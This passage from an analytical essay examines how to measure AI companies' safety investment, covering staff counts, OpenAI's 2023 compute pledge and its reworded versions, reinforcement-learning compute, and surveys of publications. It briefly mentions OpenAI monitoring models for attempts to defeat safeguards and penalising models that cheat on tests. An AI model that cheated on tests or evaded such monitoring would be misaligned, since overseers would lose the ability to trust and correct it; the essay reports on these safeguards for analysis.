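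Kokotajlo's 16 is also very close to McAleese's 15, but differences between the counts weaken this confirmation. The two figures are 13 months apart, and staff may have come and gone in between. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on "issues related to AGI safety", which could include governance researchers like himself. McAleese put governance on his other list, with another 10 people at OpenAI. If Kokotajlo's group included some of them, the comparable figure from McAleese would be between 15 and 25.

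### The two broader counts

Olson called her figure "a rough estimate", and wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money spent on making systems more powerful. According to Mentat, she did not disclose how she counted or what she treated as a safety role. Her total is more than four times the 85 people that McAleese found at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind six months earlier. xAI's safety team is too small to account for the difference, since Mentat cites reports that it had two or three people. Some of the gap could come from hiring, but most of it probably comes from a broader definition of safety roles.

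Her 3.4 percent figure also supports a weaker conclusion than the one she drew, because the other 96.6 percent of staff includes salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and the people who keep the servers running, as well as those making models more powerful. To compare safety with capability, she would need a count of capability staff.

Kolter's total of about 200 comes from someone well placed to know it, speaking in court. In *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, The Verge listed the groups he described:

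- Safety Systems
- Preparedness, which deals with the company's framework for catastrophic risks
- an alignment team, which helps train models to "align with human values"
- a model policy team, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

Kolter's figure of 200 is a company count and probably fairly complete, but it has no breakdown. He described the alignment team's job in terms that could cover both research on future systems and the behaviour training of current ones. He also testified that other teams had taken over some of the research from the dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. If the teams that took over this work are outside the safety groups, the 200 may leave out a few of the people a narrow count is meant to include.

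McAleese and Kolter could both be right. If all 15 of McAleese's researchers were among Kolter's 200, they would make up 7.5 percent of the company's safety staff. Most of the other 185 would be doing the guardrail, policy and misuse work that McAleese excluded.

### One company, recounted

The choice of denominator matters almost as much as the choice of whom to count. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report covered in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) notes that the report relied on two people with knowledge of the matter and that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The total is fair to use for both McAleese's estimate and Kolter's testimony because its date falls between them.

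The calculation also requires two pure assumptions: that 1,000 of the 4,500 are research staff, and that 300 of those work on post-training and are not already among Kolter's 200.

| Who counts as safety or alignment staff | People | Share of 4,500 employees | Divided by 1,000 research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical safety researchers | 15 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Kolter's safety groups | 200 | 4.4% | 20% |
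| Kolter's safety groups plus post-training | 500 | 11.1% | 50% |

The same company devotes either a third of 1 percent or half of its staff to alignment, depending on which jobs count as alignment work.

Some of the figures in the last column are misleading, though. Kolter's 200 includes people who write policy or investigate abuse, many of whom are probably not research staff and so would be counted in the numerator but not the denominator. If only half of the 200 were researchers, safety would have 10 percent of the research staff rather than 20, and safety and post-training together would have 40 percent rather than 50. The safety total should include only researchers when it is divided by research staff.

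With that correction, safety's share of research staff is a better guide to a company's priorities than its share of all employees. Researchers who can train and study large models are scarce, so a company has to choose whether they work on safety or something else. Hiring another salesperson lowers safety's share of all employees without taking anyone away from safety research.

By McAleese's figures, Anthropic ranks first, DeepMind second and OpenAI last. Mentat mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI, but it isn't clear whether Olson used that number. If she did, and if she also counted two or three people at xAI, then Anthropic and DeepMind would have about 170 between them, and OpenAI would rank first with more safety staff than the other two combined.

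Dividing by total staff could change the order again. If we also assume that Anthropic had 2,500 employees, it would need 112 of those 170 people to overtake OpenAI's 4.4 percent. With 100, it would have 4 percent and rank behind OpenAI. Counting post-training staff would make the order depend largely on the size of each company's post-training team, so a company could rise in a safety ranking by hiring people to improve its model's coding.

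Safety's share of all employees can fall while its share of research staff rises. OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, and to keep safety at 4.4 percent of staff it would need about 356 people in its safety groups. Suppose it had 300 instead, up from 200, with half of them researchers at both dates, while its total research staff grew from 1,000 to 1,400. Safety's share of all employees would fall from 4.4 to 3.8 percent, but its share of research staff would rise from 10 to 10.7 percent.

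Safety researchers' share of all employees could fall simply because a research laboratory is turning into a large business, and this may well be happening. Engadget reported that OpenAI planned to expand departments including sales. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a fast increase in openings for "go-to-market" roles, which involve selling products and getting customers to use them. This shift might be worrying for other reasons, but it wouldn't show that safety researchers were becoming a smaller share of all researchers.

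Comparing separate counts can produce almost any trend. In his 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese first put OpenAI at 5 people, then raised the figure to 10. Going from that 10 to his 2025 count of 15 suggests that the team grew by half. Going from Kokotajlo's original 30 to McAleese's 15 suggests that it shrank by half, and going from Kokotajlo's 16 to Kolter's 200 suggests more than twelvefold growth. Of these figures, only Kokotajlo's pair comes from one person applying one rule to one company at two dates, so it is the best evidence of a trend, but it covers only part of 2024.

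### When the teams change but the work may not

OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams many times, which makes staff counts based on team names unreliable. In 2023 it stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). A count of trust and safety staff would have fallen to zero, although many of the same people could have been doing much the same work.

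Three changes in 2026 raised the same problem.

In February, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", and the other six or seven members moved to different parts of the company. A spokesperson could not say exactly where but said they were doing similar work, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. If so, the change had very little effect on how much work got done.

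The change looks much bigger against McAleese's count than Kolter's, since seven people are almost half of 15 but only 3.5 percent of 200. McAleese might not have counted them at all, because his 15 covers only technical research. OpenAI still had an alignment team after Mission Alignment was gone, although the name might suggest otherwise. Kolter described one in May, three months later. Finding out whether any work stopped would require asking the six or seven people what they were doing before and after the move.

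In July, OpenAI merged safety with research by putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. These changes would have had almost no effect on a staff count taken the following week.

Mark Chen argued that placing a safety team inside research gives it an earlier say in decisions, while critics cited by The Next Web argued that it makes the team less independent and less able to delay or block a product. Both could be right if safety staff gained influence over a model's design but lost some of their power to stop its release. Staff counts could not show whether this happened or whether the change made no difference.

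OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says in an update that OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

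The newspaper and the company seem to have disagreed more about the word "disbanded" than about the arrangement. Both described senior staff who were each responsible for one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. An analyst might remove the whole team from the count after accepting the newspaper's description, but would keep everyone in it under the company's.

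OpenAI had made a similar change before. Weeks earlier, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* had noted that the company still had a head of preparedness. But when Candela, an earlier leader of the team, stepped down, a spokesperson had already described preparedness work as "distributed across multiple teams", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A count of the Preparedness team alone would have missed some of that work even while the team existed.

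The arrangement may matter even if headcount stayed the same. The Next Web pointed out that no single team had the whole picture, and that outsiders could no longer point to a named team as responsible. It also gave the opposing case, that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit with the engineers may fix problems sooner.

One event hints at which was closer to the truth. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Evidently someone was still doing the assessments and had enough influence to act on them. OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision, so it could have been a specialist in the new structure or a senior executive who would have done the same under the old one.

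### What a headcount cannot show

Headcounts don't account for seniority. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when he left, and he and Leike had led the company's main research programme on controlling superhuman AI. If OpenAI had replaced them with two new graduates, the count would have stayed the same. The problem is worst in a narrow count, where a handful of people may supply most of the ideas. A list of who left, like the one Goldman published, is often more informative than the net change.

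Goldman also noted that some of the most effective ways to control today's models came from people working on AGI safety. RLHF is the obvious example. If 15 researchers develop a method that hundreds of engineers then apply, the narrow count understates the researchers' contribution, and the company count doesn't show where the method came from. The two groups still aren't interchangeable, because the engineers could keep applying the old methods for some time after the researchers left.

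Some of the people with the most formal responsibility for safety are not employees. In May 2024, OpenAI set up the board committee that Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs. It makes recommendations on critical safety decisions across all of OpenAI's projects. A few part-time directors who could stop a release might matter more than a team of fifty who could only advise against it. Headcounts usually exclude the directors, and the team counts as fifty whether or not anyone has to listen to it.

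**Outside staff.** In November 2026, OpenAI described an arrangement in which four outside organisations assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. McAleese counted 94 FTEs at these four organisations in 2025, more than at the three big AI companies together. Only some of them would work on OpenAI's models at any one time, and they belong in a count of the field rather than of OpenAI's staff. But a company that brings in twenty outside assessors increases scrutiny of its models without adding to its safety headcount. That scrutiny might even be better than its own staff's, since outside assessors don't depend on the company for promotion.

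Headcount was a better measure of research effort when people did nearly all of the research. AI agents can now write code and run experiments, so a team of 15 may get much more done than it could have in 2022. Agents may not help every kind of research equally, which makes headcounts harder to compare. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) linked to a METR report on how AI was accelerating AI research and development, and also noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks.

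If AI agents speed up capability work more than safety work, a company could keep safety at 10 percent of its research staff while safety's share of the research fell. The opposite could happen where safety work is mostly running large numbers of tests, which agents may do well. How much a small team can do increasingly depends on how many agents it can run, and therefore on how much computing power the company lets it use.

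## Computing power, and what the 20 percent pledge covered

Training and running large models takes specialised chips, and AI companies never seem to have enough of them. Giving chips to safety researchers usually means taking them from somebody else, so how a company divides its chips ought to be good evidence of its priorities. Chip allocations also look harder to fudge than headcount, since renaming a team doesn't give it more chips. The best-known promise of computing power for safety research is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, and people still disagree about what the company promised.

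### What OpenAI promised

The 20 percent pledge comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote in July 2023. OpenAI was starting a team, led by the two of them, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Over those four years, it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment. "Compute" means computing power.

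OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling up methods for deployment. It said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. The opening paragraph was less precise, because OpenAI mentioned the team and then promised the computing power to "this effort", which a reader could easily take to mean the team.

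Leike gave more detail in two podcast interviews that summer. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that "secured" meant everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had ordered. He also said the computing power was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, one team might develop a method, and another that was better at running things at scale might then use most of the chips.

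In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan (2023) asked why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent. Leike answered that the number had to be large enough to show the company was serious, but that a much larger one might leave OpenAI unable to keep building leading models. He thought the pledge could plausibly exceed all other investment in alignment combined.

His plan relied on computing power far more than on staff. The team had about 20 people, and he doubted it would pass a hundred within the four years. He wanted to "turn compute into alignment". AI systems would critique difficult work to help people judge it, and other programs would automatically search the internals of models. Eventually, many copies of an AI system would do alignment research. A group that did mostly mathematical theory could be just as committed while using very little computing power.

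Leike also told Filan that half of OpenAI's old alignment team, called "practical alignment", had concentrated on GPT-4. After ChatGPT became a big product, other teams took over that work, which grew to involve probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. Leike thought the work was important, but in 2023, when he was running the new effort, he plainly saw behaviour training for products as a separate job.

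### What the team received

OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team had never come close to getting the promised amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it received an ordinary allocation in a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior staff routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

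Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had said something similar under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman with Sutskever's support, but one said the team had been short of chips from the start.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power, according to four people who had worked on or closely with it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on their article. A researcher on the team said that most of this computing power was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.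 When Leike complained, according to the article, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Tech Brew quoted Altman's remark to the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

A team's share of a company's chips can overstate its share of the computing power if its chips are older and slower. If a team has 2 percent of the chips and they run at half the average speed, it has only about 1 percent of the computing power.

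The team may not have needed its full share, which would be a more innocent explanation for at least part of the shortfall. Leike had told Wiblin that none of the field's methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team might need much less than the full amount. A new team of about 25 people could struggle to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips sensibly. That would explain why the team asked for little, but Kahn's sources said it asked for more and was refused. The refusals are probably better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the percentage, because they show what the company chose when safety researchers and other teams wanted the same chips.

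### How "superintelligence alignment" became "AI safety"

In July 2024 five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Their question left out the words "secured to date" and "superintelligence" from the original pledge.

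Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the reply on 31 July. It described a commitment to give AI safety at least 20 percent of the computing resources the company had secured, over a "multi-year period". OpenAI wrote that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". It said it was keeping the promise but did not say how much it had used so far. Altman restated the commitment on social media the next day (NDTV, 2024).

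Journalists sometimes dropped the qualifications too. BNN Bloomberg (2024) summarised the reply as a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. A year earlier the South China Morning Post had given the full wording in its story, but under a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

| Who | Share of what | Over what period | For which work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Computing power secured to date | The next four years | Superintelligence alignment |
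| Senator Schatz's office, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources it had secured | Several years | AI safety across the company |
| BNN Bloomberg, August 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Several years | Safety-related research |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who closely follows AI companies' safety commitments, called OpenAI's reply "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood that the computing power was for the Superalignment team. He later corrected himself, writing that the pledge had been to the problem of superintelligence alignment and not to a team. He still thought it excluded the post-training team's work and the near-term work of Safety Systems and Preparedness. He also thought OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge by denying the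 team computing power and a schedule for getting it, even if the literal terms required nothing before 2027.

His correction looks right. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin the same within weeks. So OpenAI could fairly tell the senators that it had never promised the computing power to a single team. It was much less justified in replacing "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", because in 2023 it had listed the safety of current models as separate work already under way.

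Under the later wording, OpenAI could count the chips it used to train ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, or to test a model before release. It might then reach 20 percent without doing any more research on superintelligence. The equivalent for staff would be announcing a narrow count and later reporting a company count.

The original boundary wasn't entirely clear either. Leike told Filan that if his team did its job well, its techniques should help align GPT-5. If the team had invented a better way to supervise difficult work and product staff had used it to train the next ChatGPT, OpenAI could reasonably have counted that training toward the pledge, since it had mentioned scaling new methods up to deployment. It would have had a much weaker case for counting ordinary RLHF, which it had said in the same announcement would not scale to superintelligence.

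### A fifth of what, and by when

People who agreed about which work qualified could still disagree about how much computing power OpenAI had pledged to it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

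To see how far apart these readings are, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year, and the company's total supply then doubled every year. It would have 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, or 1,500 altogether.

| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all 1,500 units |
|---|---|---|
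| 5% of the secured amount each year | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the secured amount each year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of everything the company has each year | 300 | 20% |

The largest amount is fifteen times the smallest. The phrase "secured to date" rules out the last row, although many people seem to have had something like it in mind. Even under the middle reading, a company that fully kept the pledge would give alignment only about 5 percent of its computing power over the period, because the pledge was for a fixed amount and the company kept growing.

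One of Wiblin's listeners raised this problem at the time, asking whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment. Leike replied that the better comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would increase by much more than a factor of three. That comparison is sensible for estimating how much alignment research will get done, but judging the company's priorities requires comparing how fast its investments in alignment and capabilities are growing.

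The 1 to 2 percent that The New Yorker reported falls short of every even schedule. In the example, it would come to 1 or 2 units in the first year, while the smallest first-year amount in the table is 5. It fits the schedule that left most of the computing power until the fourth year.

Leaving most of the computing power until later in the four years wouldn't have been absurd. Leike expected to need the most once there was an automated AI researcher to run, and he hoped to have mostly finished building one after about three years. If OpenAI had such a schedule, it doesn't appear to have told the team, which it dissolved long before the large allocations would have been due. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms. To check, outsiders would need to know how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much it had since used for superintelligence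 alignment.

### What post-training used to cost

Counting post-training as alignment would have made little difference to a computing total in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues reported the computation used to train the largest InstructGPT model in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of calculations a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with pretraining |
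|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's pretraining (learning to predict text) | 3,640 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 60 | 1.65% |

The two kinds of fine-tuning together took 64.9 petaflop/s-days, which is about 1.8 percent of the 3,640 used for pretraining and 1.75 percent of the 3,704.9 used for all training. These figures cover training the models themselves, so experiments would add some compute.

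That small amount of computing had a large effect on contractors' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues therefore concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. A computing total also leaves out the contractors' time. Anyone who judged OpenAI's commitment to behaviour training by the share of computing power it used would have badly underestimated it.

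Larger models also use more computing power to process each word, so a company that repeats the same refusal training on a model ten times the size will use roughly ten times as much. Its "investment in refusals" would appear to have grown tenfold, even though the training examples were the same.

### How reinforcement learning inflates the count

Post-training used to take little computing power, but it can now take a lot. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates this change to almost exactly the time of the pledge. He writes that a project called RLSlow produced results in mid-2023 that first made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with a lot of reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

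Few public figures show how the largest commercial models divide their training, so the best recent numbers come from small research models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covers models with 50 million to 680 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. It fits a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of text it learned from and the computing power used for reinforcement learning. The best share of the total computing budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for the smallest models to about 28 percent for the largest.

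It may not keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) divides a budget between pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Pretraining gets the largest share. As the total budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls. Both papers are about how developers should divide a budget, and OpenAI or Anthropic may do something different with a model thousands of times larger.

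Even so, 28 percent is sixteen times InstructGPT's 1.75 percent. A company that moved from one to the other and counted all post-training as alignment could report a sixteenfold increase in alignment investment, even if the entire increase went into making its models better at algebra.

The same change can make behaviour training appear to be collapsing. If a company uses 2 units of computing on behaviour training in each of two years while its total training budget grows from 100 units to 1,000, behaviour training's share falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

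| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 98 | 720 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | 0 | 278 |
| Behaviour training | 2 | 2 |
| Share under a full post-training count | 2% | 28% |
| Share for behaviour training alone | 2% | 0.2% |

The company has done the same amount of behaviour training each year, yet one analyst could report that its alignment share had grown fourteenfold and another that it had fallen by nine-tenths, from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The second analyst correctly excludes algebra, but the fall isn't good evidence of neglect if 2 units were enough for the behaviour training.

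More detailed reporting would help. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) argues that papers on reinforcement learning should report the model's size and break down computing power instead of giving a single total. The breakdown would give separate figures for generating many attempts at each task, scoring them with a feedback model if there is one, and adjusting the model.

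This breakdown would help analysts count alignment investment, because Leike's plan involved spending heavily on better feedback. But a company can also spend heavily on feedback that only measures whether a model's code runs, so analysts would also need to know what the training was for, not just which step used the chips.

One training run can have several purposes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes changes to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most capable models. The company was improving reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour across many kinds of task, and training models to be more honest about what they had done. Suppose a model is learning to write software, and the reward model now penalises it for cheating on a test. An analyst could count the whole run as alignment, because the penalty applies throughout, or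 count only the extra computing power that the penalty required, which might be close to nothing.

Counting only the extra computing power that safety work adds to a run seems the better way to judge priorities, since the company would have done the rest of the run anyway. But an effective safety measure that needs little computing power would still look like a trivial investment.

### The other 20 percent

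OpenAI said in the same August 2026 post that it had begun monitoring much more of what its most capable models did during training and testing. It estimated that this took extra computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting it. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, because the model has to write its attempts before anyone can score them.

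Some kinds of work need much more computing power than others. A detector that uses little computing power checks every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces. It passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more. Monitoring a run should therefore take more computing power when the detector flags many cases.

The new system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models use tools, for all models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power these uses represent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and customers would not pay for it.

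Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used for the inference it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gave this estimate correctly but then described it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If a company uses 1,000 units of computing power, and 300 of them go to inference that the system covers, monitoring adds 20 percent of 300, or 60 units. That is 5.7 percent of the new total of 1,060. Even if the system covered all 1,000 units, monitoring would add 200, or a sixth of the new total.

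This figure does not show that OpenAI delivered the 20 percent it pledged in 2023. The pledge was for a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by a certain date, while the monitoring estimate is a percentage of only the inference that the system covers. The pledge was also for research on an unsolved problem, whereas most of the computing power used for monitoring goes to running an existing system.

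The computing power needed for monitoring also grows with the work being monitored. If the company in the example doubled its covered inference from 300 units to 600 to train a stronger model, its monitoring would double from 60 units to 120. It could announce that it had doubled its computing power for safety, even though the increase came only from more training. If its engineers then found a way to catch the same problems with half the computing power, its investment in safety would appear to fall.

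Whether any of this counts toward the pledge depends on which wording one uses. It almost certainly counts under the wording OpenAI gave the senators, since monitoring is a safety effort and August 2026 falls within the four years. The answer is less clear under the 2023 wording. Watching current models for break-ins and data theft is mostly safety work for today's systems, but the monitoring system also looks for attempts to defeat safeguards, and methods for catching those could matter for much more capable systems.

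Some of what OpenAI gave up that summer wouldn't appear in any tally of computing power for safety. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and extended the monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work first. A delayed training run uses no chips, but it may set back a company racing its competitors more than the monitoring does.

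## Counting publications and grading companies from outside

Outsiders rarely learn how many people or chips a company assigns to safety, but they can read what it publishes. Several groups have counted papers and blog posts to estimate how much of a company's research is about safety. Their results depend on which publications they collect and on whether they treat RLHF as safety research. The InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues is a good test case, because it came from an alignment team and also led to a better product.

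### Safety's share of what companies publish

The most direct attempt is Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. He then used Google's Gemini-Flash-3 to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else.

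Finke rounded each title's probability of being about safety to a yes or a no. A title with a 51 percent probability therefore counted as much as one with 99 percent, while a title with 45 percent did not count, even if safety was the most likely of the three topics.

Finally, Finke fitted a trend for each company, using a line of joined straight segments to estimate the chance that a publication from a given date is about safety. The line can bend, so the share can rise in some years and fall in others. OpenAI's posts average only about six a year, so a handful could change the shape of its line.

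Anthropic's share fell, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke most. Finke thought that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally. But the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly overlapped, so the data provide little evidence of which company was ahead.

The title of the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, mentions neither safety nor alignment, so a model given only the title could easily classify the paper as capabilities research. The same work might have counted as safety research if the title had begun with "Aligning" instead of "Training".

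Readers raised three objections when Finke posted the study on a forum.

The first was that Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not visited. Claude listed 15 examples for one reader, including work on lie detection and a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. Several were from 2025, so leaving them out would lower the recent end of Anthropic's line in particular. Suppose Anthropic's main blog had 30 posts in a year and 10 were about safety, a share of 33 percent. Adding 12 safety posts from the alignment blog would raise the share to 22 out of 42, or 52 percent. Finke accepted the point, planned a second version including the blog, and released Gemini's classifications so others could check them.

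Another reader pointed out that DeepMind does much more research unrelated to its main language models than the other two companies, including work in the natural sciences. Companies can publish such research without helping a competitor build a better chatbot. It raises DeepMind's total and makes safety look like a smaller part of its work on language models. Finke had already advised discounting the gap between DeepMind and the others, because listing a paper in an index is different from featuring it on a company blog. Finke also thought the index was probably the better guide to how researchers spend their time.

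The same reader doubted that any public data could answer Finke's question, since companies keep most of their research on improving language models private. Finke had expected successful results to come out after perhaps six months. The reader replied that the largest companies rarely share such work, although many publish safety research, even when it is commercially useful.

The most damaging objection is that a company's publications may not reflect the research it does. If a company finishes 100 capability projects and publishes 5, and finishes 20 safety projects and publishes 15, safety makes up 75 percent of its publications but only 17 percent of its projects. If it publishes 15 capability projects the next year, safety's share of publications drops to 50 percent without any change in the research. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Finke suggested that the people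 behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, might simply have become more vocal.

Safety work can go unpublished too. The DeepMind safety researchers Finke knew seemed to have more trouble than people elsewhere getting resources or permission to publish.

### Sorting safety papers by topic

Some surveys compare kinds of safety research with one another, which can be done without knowing how much capability research a company has kept private. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. To find papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, they checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 relevant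 papers and assigned each to the topic that fitted best.

| Topic | Papers | Share of all 80 | Share of the 49 not about human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | – |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | 39% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | 13% | 20% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | 18% |
| Five smaller topics | 11 | 14% | 22% |

InstructGPT is in the first row, where Delaney and colleagues cite it as evidence that RLHF makes models more helpful and less likely to offend users. Leaving that row out cuts the total by 39 percent and makes interpretability the largest topic.

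But a narrow count shouldn't leave out the whole row, because the category also covers debate between AI systems and the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones, which nearly everyone regards as alignment research. One reader complained that it took in basically any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. A narrow count would therefore fall between 49 and 80, and someone would have to review the 31 papers to get the exact number.

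*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, lists RLHF under "value learning" and has a separate heading for scalable oversight. An analyst who used those headings could more easily remove papers like InstructGPT and keep the research on debate.

Delaney and colleagues also considered which research companies had commercial reasons to do. They expected companies to prefer RLHF, which quickly makes a product more useful, to methods such as debate that might need years of work. They didn't expect the incentives to improve much for three neglected topics: deliberately building simple models that misbehave so that researchers can study them, the risks from AI systems interacting, and new designs that would be safe from the start. Those topics had three papers in total. That count leaves out some additional work, since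 a company might do more interpretability research than its customers would pay for, but it suggests that the additionality test would remove many more papers than the 31 on human feedback.

The survey's smallest numbers need the most care. It found no papers on interacting AI systems, yet DeepMind had a team called Game Theory and Multi-Agent and had published relevant work. The search missed some of it because the titles lacked the right words or the first author worked elsewhere. Companies may also hold back research on resisting attacks because publishing it could help attackers, and research on better RLHF because competitors could use it to improve their own products.

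*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a broader survey, identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability (about 12 percent) among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. It found that the companies were increasingly concentrating on model alignment and testing before release, and paying less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. Someone worried about superintelligence might welcome this shift, although some of it could be toward research that mainly improves products, because "model alignment" can also mean work like InstructGPT.

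### When post-training has many staff and few papers

Arb Research reviews the whole field each year, including universities and independent researchers. Its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* organises about 800 links by research agenda. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They left out work on misuse and policy but included post-training under "iterative alignment", which they describe as nudging models by optimising their output. InstructGPT would fit in this category.

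The review estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" do this work, nearly as many as McAleese counted in all of technical AI safety. Yet it lists only 16 outputs for methods that change a model after pretraining. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, estimates that 2 to 20 FTEs research how to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and the review lists four outputs for that research.

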